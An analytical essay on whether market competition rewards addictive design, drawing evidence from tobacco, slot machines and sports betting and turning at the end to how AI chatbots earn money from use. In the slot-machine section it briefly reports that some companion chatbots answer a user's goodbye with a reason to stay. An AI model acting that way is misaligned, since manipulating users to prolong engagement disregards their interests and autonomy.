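A cigarette maker can change how much nicotine the tobacco contains and how quickly it reaches the smoker. The amount depends largely on the blend of leaf. Ammonia compounds make smoke less acidic, which leaves more of the nicotine in a "free" form that the body absorbs quickly. Gilmore (2005), in *Tobacco and Transition*, notes that additives such as sweeteners and chocolate may make cigarettes more palatable to first-time users and increase the nicotine they deliver.

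Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Ten years later, Claude Teague, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, tried to explain why Philip Morris's Marlboro was gaining on Reynolds's brands. He linked Marlboro's sales to less acidic smoke with more free nicotine, and listed ways for Reynolds to get the same effect.

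In Teague's memo, one company changes its design because a rival's design is taking its customers, which is close to what Ichihashi and Kim's model describes. The memo is weaker evidence that nicotine delivery caused Marlboro's success, because Teague was working from a correlation and Marlboro also had famously effective advertising. In a later experiment, smokers absorbed about as much nicotine from a brand with little ammonia as from one with much more.

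Cigarette companies also designed "light" cigarettes, many of which have tiny holes in the filter that let in air and thin the smoke. A testing machine that takes puffs of a fixed size therefore records less nicotine and less tar, the residue that does much of the damage. Smokers compensate by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, or by covering the holes with their fingers. Suppose the machine records 0.6 milligrams of nicotine and 6 milligrams of tar. A smoker used to 1.2 milligrams of nicotine can get it by drawing in twice as much smoke, but she will also take in about 12 milligrams of tar.

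In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major American cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades. She found that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction while publicly denying that they did so. She also found that they promoted light cigarettes as less harmful although they knew smokers compensated for the lower nicotine by taking more or deeper puffs. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

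Her findings help explain why competition didn't drive addictiveness to zero. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, rivals undercut each other because users can compare designs before they join. Smokers could compare only prices, taste, advertising and misleading machine readings. Existing smokers also had little use for a less addictive cigarette. Philip Morris test-marketed one with almost no nicotine, called Next, in 1989, and it sold badly. People who hadn't started smoking would have gained the most from it.

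In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, John Calfee gives a more favourable account of competition, arguing that the industry pushed for safer cigarettes and federal agencies stopped it. Companies did advertise against one another on health in the early 1950s, which is roughly the kind of rivalry that Rosenquist and colleagues hope for in social media. But as light cigarettes show, when buyers can't observe the harm, companies can compete on a number that stands for it, and improve that number without making the product much safer.

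### Opening markets to foreign brands

In the 1980s, the United States threatened trade sanctions against Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand to make them admit American cigarettes. Government monopolies had controlled all four markets. Chaloupka and Laixuthai (1996), in *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, compared consumption in ten Asian countries, including these four, from 1970 to 1991. They estimated that in 1991 people in the four countries smoked nearly 10% more, and American companies' market share was 600% higher, than if the markets had stayed closed. Most of the American companies' sales came from smokers who switched from domestic brands.

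The estimate covers everything that changed with the trade agreements, so it can't separate the effect of price from the effects of advertising and design. In a later summary, Chaloupka (2013) attributes the increase to more competition, lower prices and more extensive marketing. If smokers in the four countries responded to price as Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated for Americans, prices would have had to fall by about 13% on the long-run estimate, or 25% on the short-run one, to explain the whole increase.

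Prices fell in some places. Gilmore says foreign companies absorbed tax rises in Thailand and Japan instead of passing them on. Advertising also grew, and cigarettes rose from the fortieth most advertised product on Japanese television to the second. Thailand banned most cigarette advertising, so it might have shown the effect of lower prices without advertising, but the companies found ways around the ban.

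Taiwan opened its cigarette market to imports in 1987. Wen, Cheng and colleagues report in *The impact of the cigarette market opening in Taiwan* that imports grew from under 2% of the market in 1986 to 48% in 2000. Annual consumption per person rose from 1,604 cigarettes in 1986 to 1,717 in 1990 and 1,840 in 2000. Smoking among adult men had been declining, but it rose after the opening. Among men aged 18 to 25, the smoking rate rose from 37.3% in 1986 to 42.0% in 1990.

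The trade agreement allowed each company only 120 magazine advertisements a year and confined promotions to shops. Foreign companies increased their advertising spending more than fivefold between 1995 and 2000, partly by putting cigarette brand names in television advertisements for other things. That increase came too late to explain the jump in smoking by 1990. Distribution may have mattered more at first, because the companies began selling cigarettes through thousands of unlicensed roadside stalls that offered betel quid, a chewed stimulant.

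Competition also changed the domestic product. Taiwan's state monopoly made no light cigarettes before 1988. As foreign light brands took its customers, it raised the share of light cigarettes in its output to 30% by 1992 and 100% by 2002. But when a foreign competitor tested the monopoly's light cigarettes, they yielded 18 to 24 milligrams of tar, above the usual maximum of 15 for cigarettes sold as light.

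Wen and colleagues compare Taiwan only with its own past, so other changes, such as rising incomes, may account for part of the increase. On the other hand, smuggled cigarettes made up about 15% of the market in the early 1990s, and if official figures missed them, consumption rose by more than Wen and colleagues report. In response to the opening, the government also started anti-smoking programmes in schools and passed a comprehensive tobacco control law in 1997, which presumably reduced smoking in later years.

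Freer trade has not increased smoking everywhere. *Trade Liberalization and Tobacco Control* (2014) describes a study of Southeast Asia from 1999 to 2012 that found no clear link between liberalization and consumption. The researchers suggest that multinational companies were already so well established there that lower trade barriers changed little. Gilmore also cites an analysis of 42 countries in which openness to trade was associated with more smoking in poor countries but had no significant effect in rich ones. Competition seems to have increased smoking most in places where many people didn't yet smoke and no sophisticated sellers had operated before.

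### From state monopoly to private owner

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a second experiment. Gilmore compared seven former Soviet countries where multinational tobacco companies invested heavily in the early to mid-1990s with five where they did not. Between 1991 and 2001, annual consumption per person aged 15 and over rose 56% in the first group, from 1,712 to 2,679 cigarettes, and fell slightly in the second, from 2,024 to 1,996.

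The true effect is probably smaller than this gap. Around 1990, about half of the Soviet Union's cigarette factories were closed and smokers queued through the night, so some of the later growth was recovery from a shortage. It can't all have been recovery, because consumption across the region rose above its 1980s peak. Gilmore also warns that smuggling from countries with investment to countries without it would exaggerate the difference. The companies also chose where to invest, and they may have picked countries where sales were likely to grow anyway. Tajikistan, one of the countries without investment, went through a civil war.

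Russian surveys are another reason for caution. *Time trends in smoking in Russia* reports that the share of men who smoked hardly changed for decades before 2008. Among women, it rose from 6.9% in 1992 to 15% in 2003, according to *Tobacco control in the Russian Federation*. If about 60% of men smoked throughout, the increase among women would have added only about an eighth to the number of smokers. The rest of the growth in consumption must have come from people smoking more cigarettes each, the end of the shortage, or errors in the data.

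Gilmore considered a statistical analysis that would account for changes in incomes, prices and advertising, but hyperinflation and new currencies made the financial data too unreliable. Separate evidence shows that real cigarette prices in Russia fell by more than 40% over about a decade, though probably mostly after 2001. Advertising, which the Soviet Union had banned, became ubiquitous.

Cigarettes became milder. In the 1980s, the median Soviet cigarette yielded 25 milligrams of tar and 1.6 of nicotine in machine tests, compared with 14 and 1.1 for American ones. The multinationals introduced filtered and smoother brands, some aimed at women. In Gilmore's 2001 survey, 31% of Russian women under 30 smoked, compared with 2.5% of those 60 and over. The survey doesn't show how many younger women started because of the new brands, but milder smoke removes one of the main obstacles to starting.

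In Ichihashi and Kim's model, an addictive feature makes a service less worth joining, so their definition of addictiveness doesn't cover smoother cigarettes. A smoother cigarette is more attractive to a beginner and still leads to a habit, so a company doesn't have to give up new customers to keep its old ones. Someone who underestimates how her wants will change, as in Loewenstein and colleagues' model, is especially likely to accept such a product.

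These studies are also weaker tests of competition than they seem, because privatization did not always bring rivals. *Tobacco Industry Manipulation of Tobacco Excise and Tobacco Advertising Policies* documents how Philip Morris tried to avoid a competitive tender in the Czech Republic and, once it had a production monopoly, sought legislation to keep competitors out. Gilmore found that advertising grew even in countries where one multinational had a monopoly on manufacturing. Gilmore, Fooks and McKee's 2011 review of research on privatization found that private owners advertised more, distributed cigarettes more effectively, charged less and lobbied against tobacco control.

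Privatization in these countries mainly replaced a seller that barely tried to increase demand with one that did. The monopolist in Ichihashi and Kim's model seeks profit as much as its rivals would, but a Soviet ministry with no advertising and broken machinery did not behave that way. The privatization studies therefore show that profit-seeking sellers can increase smoking, but provide little evidence on whether several such sellers increase it more than one does.

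In South Africa's concentrated market, cigarette prices rose by more than the tax did, so market power does not always keep prices low. Koch (2004), in *Duopoly competition for rational addicts*, attributes the extra increase to factors other than the tax. He also warns that when sellers consider their customers' habits in setting prices, those prices depend partly on demand, which makes it harder to estimate how price affects smoking.

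### The 1971 advertising ban

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 2, 1971. The ban limited one way that companies in a mature market competed. The companies had offered to stop broadcast advertising if Congress protected them from antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to do so could have been illegal.

Cigarette companies had several reasons to accept an advertising ban. If advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, each company has to pay for it because the others do, and all of them save money if they stop together. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports this account, reporting that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but did stimulate competition before it. Broadcasters had also been required to run anti-smoking messages,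 which largely disappeared along with the commercials. The Senate bill also restricted state and local regulation of cigarettes, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. A 1979 commentary from the Cato Institute called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

Cigarette sales rose after the ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. Anti-smoking messages went off the air at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that the commercials had been ineffective.

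*The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that the companies' advertising spending dropped sharply but passed its old level within five years, as they moved into other media. In its model, industry dynamics (how the rivals' positions and responses developed over time) account for 74% of the rebound, and learning accounts for 26%.

There is good evidence that the advertising ban saved the companies money temporarily, but the evidence that it made them more profitable in the long run is mixed. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with the same brand, which helps established companies, but also more sensitive to price, which makes it harder to charge more. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined how the ban affected the companies' share returns and got results that conflicted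 with an earlier study's.

This partly fits Ichihashi and Kim's prediction that a cap on every rival's addictive features can raise all their profits. But their cap limits addictiveness as a whole, while the 1971 law banned cigarette advertising only on television and radio, leaving companies free to use magazines, billboards and sponsorship. Similarly, a rule against infinite scrolling might save app makers little money if they could compete just as hard with notifications.

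### Juul

More recently, a new company competed on nicotine delivery with Juul, an e-cigarette that went on sale in the United States in June 2015. Many small companies and several large ones already sold e-cigarettes, but most of their products used a form of nicotine that is harsh at high concentrations. Juul combined nicotine with benzoic acid, which made the vapour smoother, and its pods contained 5% nicotine, well above what was then typical.

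Juul had 29% of American retail e-cigarette sales by December 2017 and about 75% a year later. In December 2018, Altria, the owner of Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul. Rivals brought out pods with as much nicotine as Juul's or more, and researchers at Stanford described a "nicotine arms race".

E-cigarette use among teenagers rose at the same time. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019. In 2019, more than half of those users named Juul as their usual brand. Nicotine is only one possible cause, since Juul was also small, easy to hide, sold in sweet flavours and promoted on social media.

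An e-cigarette that delivers a lot of nicotine could be an improvement for an adult smoker. Someone trying to give up cigarettes needs a substitute that satisfies her, and trials have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help some smokers quit. But the high nicotine delivery she values can also addict a teenager who has never smoked.

American regulators have been slow to settle the matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered Juul off the market in June 2022, suspended the order within weeks, and authorized Juul's tobacco- and menthol-flavored products in July 2025. A 2009 law lets the FDA reduce the nicotine in cigarettes but not require its complete removal. In January 2025 the agency proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco in cigarettes and some other burned products, a small fraction of the usual amount. The limit won't bind companies unless the agency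 issues a final rule, and it would not apply to e-cigarettes.

### What carries over to software

Regulators can set a limit of 0.7 milligrams because nicotine is a single chemical that laboratories can measure. A chatbot's appeal may come from its memory, tone, flattery, notifications and usefulness, and there is no unit for measuring their combined effect. Regulators could instead limit something easier to measure, such as session length. But a company could then end the session on time and send a notification an hour later, much as a light cigarette passes a machine test while the smoker takes bigger puffs.

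Price also affects use differently in the two markets. Every extra pack brings a cigarette company more revenue and costs the smoker more money, so price cuts can increase smoking and taxes can reduce it. A chatbot subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing for another message, so competition can't increase use by lowering the price per message, and the company has to pay for the extra computing. The maker of an ad-supported chatbot earns more from heavier use, as a cigarette company does, but its users still pay nothing per message.

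The largest difference between tobacco and chatbots is the health evidence. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and Judge Kessler could draw on half a century of research. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so nobody has followed its users for even five years. The tobacco record is a reason to collect health evidence on chatbots early, but it can't replace that evidence, because many popular products that worried people at first turned out to do little harm.

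Some of the tobacco findings should apply more widely. Competition did little to restrain addictive design when buyers couldn't see it, and companies copied rivals whose products seemed to hold customers better. A software company can do this faster. Philip Morris had to sell every Marlboro smoker much the same cigarette, while an app maker can try two versions on a million people, keep the one people use more, and test again the following week.

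## What does gambling-machine design show about building for compulsion?

A modern slot machine is a computer, so its maker can change almost any part of the game by changing the software. Slot machines therefore resemble apps and chatbots more than cigarettes do. Players also pay for every bet, so researchers can measure part of the cost of heavy use in money.

### How a slot machine works

A random number generator determines the result of each spin. It runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, 2019). When a player presses the button, the machine converts the current value into a set of reel positions. The spinning reels only display a result that the computer has already chosen. A win is therefore no more likely after a long run of losses, and practice doesn't help.

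The software also controls how often each symbol appears. Suppose a machine has three reels, each with 22 stops, one of them the jackpot symbol. If every stop were equally likely, three jackpot symbols would line up on average once in 22³ = 10,648 spins. But the software can pick from a longer "virtual reel" of, say, 64 numbers, and assign only one of them to the jackpot symbol. The jackpot then comes up on average once in 64³ = 262,144 spins, although the reels look the same.

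Virtual reels can also make a loss look close to a win. If the software assigns one of the 64 numbers to the jackpot symbol and six to each of the two stops beside it, the symbol will land just above or below the winning line twelve times, on average, for every time it lands on the line. On an evenly weighted reel, the ratio would be two to one. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of manufacturers' design documents which found that near wins can occur much more often than chance would produce.

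The house edge is the share of each bet that the machine keeps on average. A player's expected loss is

expected loss per hour = stake × plays per hour × house edge

At $1 a play, 600 plays an hour and a house edge of 8%, a player can expect to lose $1 × 600 × 0.08 = $48 an hour. She bets $600 in that hour, but much of it is money she has just won back. If she brings $100 and plays until it is gone, she will last about two hours on average.

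The house edge is the real price of playing, and it is hard for players to see. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Having Multiple Versions of the Same Slot Machine Game* summarizes research by Harrigan and Dixon on games whose versions pay back between 85% and 98% of what people bet. At the speed and stake above, $100 lasts just over an hour on the 85% version and more than eight hours on the 98% version. Harrigan and Dixon argue that the high-payback versions carry the greater risk of gambling problems. A lower edge saves money for someone who stops after a fixed time, but it lets someone who can't stop play for much longer.

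### Random rewards and near misses

Slot machines pay out unpredictably. Experiments since the 1950s have shown that after rewards stop, animals keep responding longer if the rewards used to come at random than if they came every time. Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food that arrived one time in five, with eight birds in each test. After the food stopped, the birds averaged between 573 and 784 pecks over five sessions. These tests had no comparison group with predictable rewards, so they don't show how much of the persistence came from randomness. The same comparison is hard to make with slot machines, because a game with predictable payouts would not be gambling.

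The evidence on near misses is more contested. A near miss is a loss that looks like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon when three cherries pay. A basketball player can learn something about her throw from a shot that almost goes in, but a near miss on a slot machine doesn't help predict the next spin. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses still encourage people to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner.

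Pisklak and colleagues argue that two experiments researchers often cite in support have serious weaknesses. In the first, Kassinove and Schare let people play 50 spins on a simulated machine that produced near misses 15%, 30% or 45% of the time, then removed all wins and near misses. The 30% group played another 10.3 spins on average, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 for the other groups. But the spread within the 30% group was larger than its average, so a few very persistent players could explain the difference.

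In the second study, Côté and colleagues gave people 48 spins with 12 near misses and 9 wins, then stopped the wins. People played longer if near misses continued. But every win in the first phase had come right after a near miss, so players had learned that a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, which isn't true of ordinary slot machines.

Several attempts to repeat such findings failed. Reid tried twice to reproduce an earlier near-miss experiment and found no significant effect. Ghezzi and colleagues found an effect in only one of three experiments, and it was strongest when 66% of spins were near misses, not 30%. Sundali and colleagues examined the betting of 36 people at electronic roulette terminals in a casino, and found no sign that near misses made them play longer or place more bets.

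Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 296 students, 178 of whom played past the first 300 spins and reached a phase without wins. In that phase, some saw near misses where the wins had been, and others saw losses that looked less like wins. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. The students may not have resembled regular gamblers, though. Each play cost 5 cents and won 40 cents one time in five, so the game paid out more than it took in until the wins stopped. Pisklak told the University of Alberta that other researchers should test problem gamblers in particular.

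Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) got more positive results in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*. They registered their predictions in advance and ran four studies of 148 to 172 people each on a simulated machine where one spin in three was a near miss. After a near miss, people said they felt more motivated to continue than after an ordinary loss. They also started the next spin sooner and bet more on it. People found near misses more pleasant than other losses, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

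These results are compatible if near misses mainly affect the next bet rather than the decision to stop. A preregistered study of scratch cards by Stange and Dixon, which FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* lists as a mixed replication, fits this explanation. Near misses increased people's urge to gamble but not the number of cards they bought. Even a small effect on each bet can cost players money. If near misses made the player in the earlier example play 5% faster and bet 5% more each time, her expected loss would rise from $48 an hour to about $53.

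### Losses that sound like wins

Many modern machines let people bet on several lines at once. In an example from Barton and colleagues, a player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in total, and wins 30. She has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the music and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Suppose ten such spins, at 75 credits each, produce one payout of 540 credits, five of 30 and four of nothing. The player has bet 750 credits and received 690, so the machine has kept 8%. It has presented six of the spins as wins, though only one paid more than she bet on it.

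In a systematic review, Barton and colleagues found five studies in which players overestimated how often they had won. In two of these, the sounds contributed to the error. In one group of players, 94% preferred machines with many lines to machines with one. Part of this preference may have other causes, since spreading a bet over many lines also makes losses more gradual. The findings are more consistent than those on near misses, but they come from only 11 studies, most of them Canadian.

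Disguised losses matter to the economic argument because a player who thinks she is winning more often than she is will underestimate what an hour of play costs. In Ichihashi and Kim's draft, a similar mistake about addictiveness leads competing companies to make their services more addictive.

### Taking out the pauses

Mechanical slot machines made people wait while they inserted coins, pulled a lever and watched the reels slow down. Buttons and video screens made games three to four times faster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design*. A player's expected hourly loss rises in proportion to the speed of play. At $1 a play and an 8% house edge, going from 200 plays an hour to 600 raises that loss from $16 to $48.

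Faster play may also be harder to stop. Loba and colleagues (2001) varied the speed and sound of video gambling games for 60 regular players, about half of them pathological gamblers. The pathological gamblers enjoyed the slow, silent version less and reported that stopping was harder when the game was fast and loud. The experiment changed speed and sound together, so it can't separate their effects.

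Putting pauses back might not help. Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) had 141 students play computer blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The longer break increased their craving to continue. A pause may help only if it gives people a reason or an easy opportunity to leave.

Players' beliefs about the machine may also affect how much they gamble. In an experiment by Paolo Riva and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, students gambled more on an online slot machine after reading a description of it as having intentions of its own. A companion chatbot gives this impression just by talking, without any such description.

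### Time on device

Schüll, an anthropologist, spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). She describes an industry that came to focus less on attracting large bets and more on "time on device", or how long a person stays at the machine. Many of the heavy players she met wanted to stay in what they called the zone, where they stopped noticing time and their worries. They didn't expect to get rich, and they valued winnings mainly because the money let them keep playing.

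Designers served these players with small stakes and frequent small payouts. Suppose a machine takes 25-cent bets, 600 times an hour, with a 10% edge. It costs the player $15 an hour, so $100 lasts more than six hours instead of two. If she was going to lose the whole $100 anyway, the casino gains only if the longer session leads her to spend money she had meant to take home or to come back sooner.

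From the 1980s, casinos also tracked individual players through loyalty cards. Players inserted the cards into the machines, which recorded what they bet, how fast they played and when they left. Schüll describes how the casino company Harrah's estimated how much each customer could lose before leaving unhappy. As a customer's losses approached that amount, an employee would bring her a small gift or bonus. This was an early form of engagement optimization, in which the casino predicted when a particular person would stop and intervened just before. Some companion chatbots do something similar when they answer a goodbye with a reason to stay.

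Competition between manufacturers probably contributed, though this is an inference from Ichihashi and Kim's model. A casino gains little when one of its machines takes players from another. But rival manufacturers make the machines, and casinos replace the ones that earn least, so a manufacturer profits from holding a player's attention even when the casino's total revenue stays the same.

Schüll's interviews show how the design works on people who have trouble stopping, but not how common such people are. The industry usually replies that most customers know they are buying entertainment. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, a trade group, told Fortune that people consider legal sports betting good value for their entertainment money and don't expect to profit. The same argument applies to slot machines. Forty-eight dollars an hour is less than many people pay for a concert,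 and a person who goes home after losing the $100 she brought has spent the evening as she planned.

By the economic definition, the problem starts when a gambler withdraws another $300 she had meant to keep. The industry offers limits on deposits and wagers, which could serve as commitment devices. Jennifer Shatley, who runs an industry association for responsible online gambling, told Fortune that customers underuse these tools because they think the tools are only for people with a gambling problem. Low use of these limits, like low use of programs for quitting smoking, doesn't show that few people need help.

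### Where the revenue comes from

The entertainment argument is weaker if most of the money comes from people who are not in control of their gambling. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. They made up less than 1% of adults. The range is wide because heavy gamblers often report their losses inaccurately.

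More recently, a Gemini Research study attributed 71% of Connecticut's legal gambling revenue to problem and at-risk gamblers, who make up 7% of the state's residents, Fortune reports. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Australian one because the "at-risk" group includes people who don't have a gambling disorder.

Records from gambling accounts don't rely on gamblers' memories. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and the research organization NatCen analysed about 140,000 British online accounts and found that 5% of betting accounts produced about 86% of betting revenue. But account data are limited too, because a person who loses a lot may simply be rich.

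Which designs are profitable changes when a company depends on a few customers for most of its revenue. Suppose a gambling site has 100 customers. Five lose $1,000 a month each and the other 95 lose $10 each, so the five provide $5,000 of the site's $5,950 monthly revenue. A new feature annoys 20 of the light users, who leave, and raises the heavy users' losses by 5%. The site loses $200 a month and gains $250, so it profits even though most of the customers affected disliked the change.

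Safety features have the opposite problem. If a spending limit halved the heavy users' losses, the site would lose $2,500 a month and need 250 new light users to replace that revenue. Its operator may sincerely want customers to gamble responsibly and still be unable to afford it if they all did.

This resembles the free platform in Bhargava's model, which keeps the users who respond to addictive features while driving others away. The effect is stronger in gambling because revenue per customer has almost no upper limit. A gambler can lose her savings in a night, whereas a feed can sell at most 24 hours of one person's attention per day.

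### When fewer machines led to more spending

In 2017, Italy tried to reduce gambling by removing some of the machines. *Addictive Consumption, Imperfect Substitutes and Self Control* (Deiana, Dragone and Giua, 2024) presents a model to explain why this may have backfired.

In the model, people live along a line with a gambling venue at each end. Each person decides whether to travel to a venue and then how much of her budget, m, to gamble. Her level of addiction, a, grows as she gambles and fades over time, like the consumption stock in Becker and Murphy's model. But she ignores how gambling now will affect her addiction later.

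The new element is the cost of resisting temptation. An addicted person at a venue wants to gamble her whole budget, and holding back is unpleasant. If she gambles s, this costs her

a × σ × (m − s)

where σ is how tempting the venue is. Suppose a = 2, σ = 0.05 and she has €50. If she gambles €10, resisting the urge to gamble the other €40 costs her 2 × 0.05 × 40 = 4. Every further euro she gambles reduces this cost by 0.10. Someone with no addiction (a = 0) pays nothing to resist.

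If the venue becomes twice as tempting, stopping at €10 causes 8 units of discomfort instead of 4. This makes visiting less attractive, so some people stay away or go to the other venue. But each euro gambled now relieves 0.20 units of discomfort, so those who still come gamble more. Total spending at the venue can therefore rise or fall. A longer journey reduces the number of visitors without changing how much each one gambles, so total spending there can only fall.

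An Italian law required a cut of about 35% in the most common type of slot machine by April 2018, starting with areas that had many machines and with machines that earned little. Deiana and colleagues identified 221 municipalities that fitted this description and compared them with the rest of Italy's 7,877 from 2015 to 2019. Machines per person fell 21% more there than elsewhere, and the number of venues fell 11% more. Yet spending on slot machines, net of winnings, rose by 25%, or about €30 a person.

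Longer journeys can't explain a rise, so Deiana and colleagues suggest that crowding made the remaining venues more tempting. Waiting may have increased players' craving, players may have encouraged one another, or crowding may have reduced the stigma of playing. These explanations fit the blackjack experiment, in which a longer break increased craving, but the Italian data don't measure temptation directly. The 221 municipalities qualified partly because their machines earned little in 2016, so some of the rise could be a recovery from a poor year.

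In a household survey, however, average spending on gambling fell by about 29% in regions with more exposure to the cut. Deiana and colleagues argue that the increase came from people prone to addiction, using heavy spending on alcohol as a proxy. But their estimates imply that gambling spending fell in these households too, by about 23%, compared with 35% in other households. The estimates imply a rise only among the least educated heavy drinkers, of about 9%, and that figure is imprecise.

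The survey probably misses most gambling, however. Only 13% of households reported any, and those households averaged about €24 a month, or about €37 a year when spread across all households. Official records show about €121 a year *per person* on slot machines alone in the average municipality. The official data are therefore better evidence on total spending, but they leave open who spent more. Nationally, spending on slot machines stayed about level while a third of the common machines disappeared, so the cut did much less than its supporters had hoped.

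### Sports betting since 2018

Companies in the United States recently rushed into a habit-forming market, sports betting. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from allowing it, and by 2026 about 39 states had legalized it in some form. Fortune reports that annual revenue grew from $441 million in 2018 to more than $16.6 billion in 2025. It also describes generous sign-up bonuses, which resemble the introductory offers that Farrell and Klemperer discuss.

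States legalized sports betting at different times, so economists can compare households in states that had just legalized it with households in states that hadn't. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, did this with bank and credit card records from 230,171 households, covering 26 legalizations up to September 2023. Betting households deposited an average of $180 a quarter. About two thirds of them made more than one deposit, and their deposits tended to grow. Habit formation could explain this growth, but so could advertising and greater familiarity with the apps.

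After legalization, spending on lottery tickets and online poker did not fall, but net investment in shares fell by about 14%. Baker and colleagues estimate that each dollar deposited with a betting site reduced investment by just under a dollar. Their estimate relies on the fact that men bet much more than women, and it assumes that legalization changed men's investing relative to women's only through betting. Households with little financial slack also increased their credit card balances by $368 more than others did. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report that the effects are concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings.

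Credit reports show harm too, but its size is uncertain. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio used the records of about 7 million people in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*. They found that legalizing any sports betting lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, while adding online betting where people could already bet in person lowered them by about 12. Goss and Mangrum estimate in *Sports Betting Across Borders* (2026) that legalization lowered the median score by about 1 point and raised the share of people seriously behind on a debt by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%.

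The 12-point decline is hard to reconcile with Goss and Mangrum's finding that only about 3% of people took up betting. If those people accounted for the whole decline, they would have lost an average of about 400 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. Either many more people bet than the spending data capture, or the estimate includes other differences between the states. Goss and Mangrum's result implies that new bettors became about 10 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their debts, which is large but believable. That calculation assumes that legalization affected only people who started betting because of it.

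Goss and Mangrum have further evidence that betting is the cause. People must be physically in a legal state to bet, and spending also rose in counties where betting was illegal but a legal state was within 15 miles. The rise was about 14% of that in legal counties. Debt problems rose there too, with the increase concentrated among people under 40. In *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), they add that deposits per bettor have been level since 2022, so the market is now growing mainly by adding bettors. This doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because new customers who bet little can keep the average level while existing customers deposit more.

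Other studies suggest wider effects. Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, calculate that legalization in nine states left 284,000 more households without enough food, and that the effect appeared during the football season. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reports that online searches for help with gambling addiction rose 23% above the expected level. Some of that rise may reflect greater awareness, since betting advertisements often include a helpline number.

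Financial harm alone doesn't show that people bet more than they want to. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, tested this in a field experiment with frequent bettors. On average, participants expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar bet. This weakens the industry's claim that customers see betting as buying entertainment, because on average these customers didn't expect to pay for it. Brown and colleagues also found significant self-control problems, though these distorted betting less than overoptimism did. The sample was 444 high-volume bettors (Stanford IFDM, 2026), so the results may not apply to people who bet on one game a year.

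A loss of 7.5 cents per dollar is close to the 8% edge in the slot machine example. The main difference is how fast people can bet. Someone who bets $20 on each of five games a week loses $7.50 a week on average. But apps now take bets on single events within a game, such as the speed of the next pitch in baseball. A hundred such bets of $5 in one evening would cost $37.50 on average at the same edge, which is not far from the loss in an hour at the slot machine.

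The legalization studies measure the combined effect of easier access, heavy advertising and many new sellers, so they can't show how much of the harm came from competition. Hollenbeck and colleagues' comparison of online and in-person betting suggests access matters a great deal. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers could compare states such as New Hampshire, which has allowed only one online sportsbook, with states such as New Jersey, which allows many.

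## How do AI companies earn money from use, and does it reward compulsion?

A casino keeps, on average, a share of every bet, so it gains when people gamble more. An AI company can lose money when someone uses its product more, because each reply takes computing power and the user may pay nothing extra. Whether the company profits from compulsive use therefore depends on how it charges.

A simple formula for the monthly profit from one user is

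profit = F × r + (a − c) × m

where F is the subscription fee, r is the chance that she renews, a is the advertising revenue from each message, c is the computing cost of each message, and m is the number of messages she sends. One more message brings in a and costs c. It may also change r, by making her more or less likely to stay.

Short replies are cheap to serve. Rijo's *Explaining inference cost* (2026) puts the cost of an answer at under a cent, and half a cent is a reasonable figure for examples. The real cost is higher when a company is short of computing power, because each reply then uses capacity that someone else could have had. Nick Turley, who leads OpenAI's work on ChatGPT, said in an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) that this shortage forces the company to make very hard trade-offs.

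### Flat subscriptions

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sees no ads. If she sends 100 more messages, the company spends another 50 cents and earns nothing directly. It would recover that from a single renewal only if the extra messages raised her chance of renewing by at least 2.5 percentage points, since 0.025 × $20 = $0.50.

A much smaller rise is enough if it lasts. Say she sends 400 messages a month, which leaves the company $18, and has a 90% chance of renewing each month. She will stay ten months on average and bring in $180. If a new feature leads her to send 500 messages a month, the company makes only $17.50 a month. It still earns slightly more in total if her chance of renewing rises to 90.3%, because she will then stay about 10.3 months on average.

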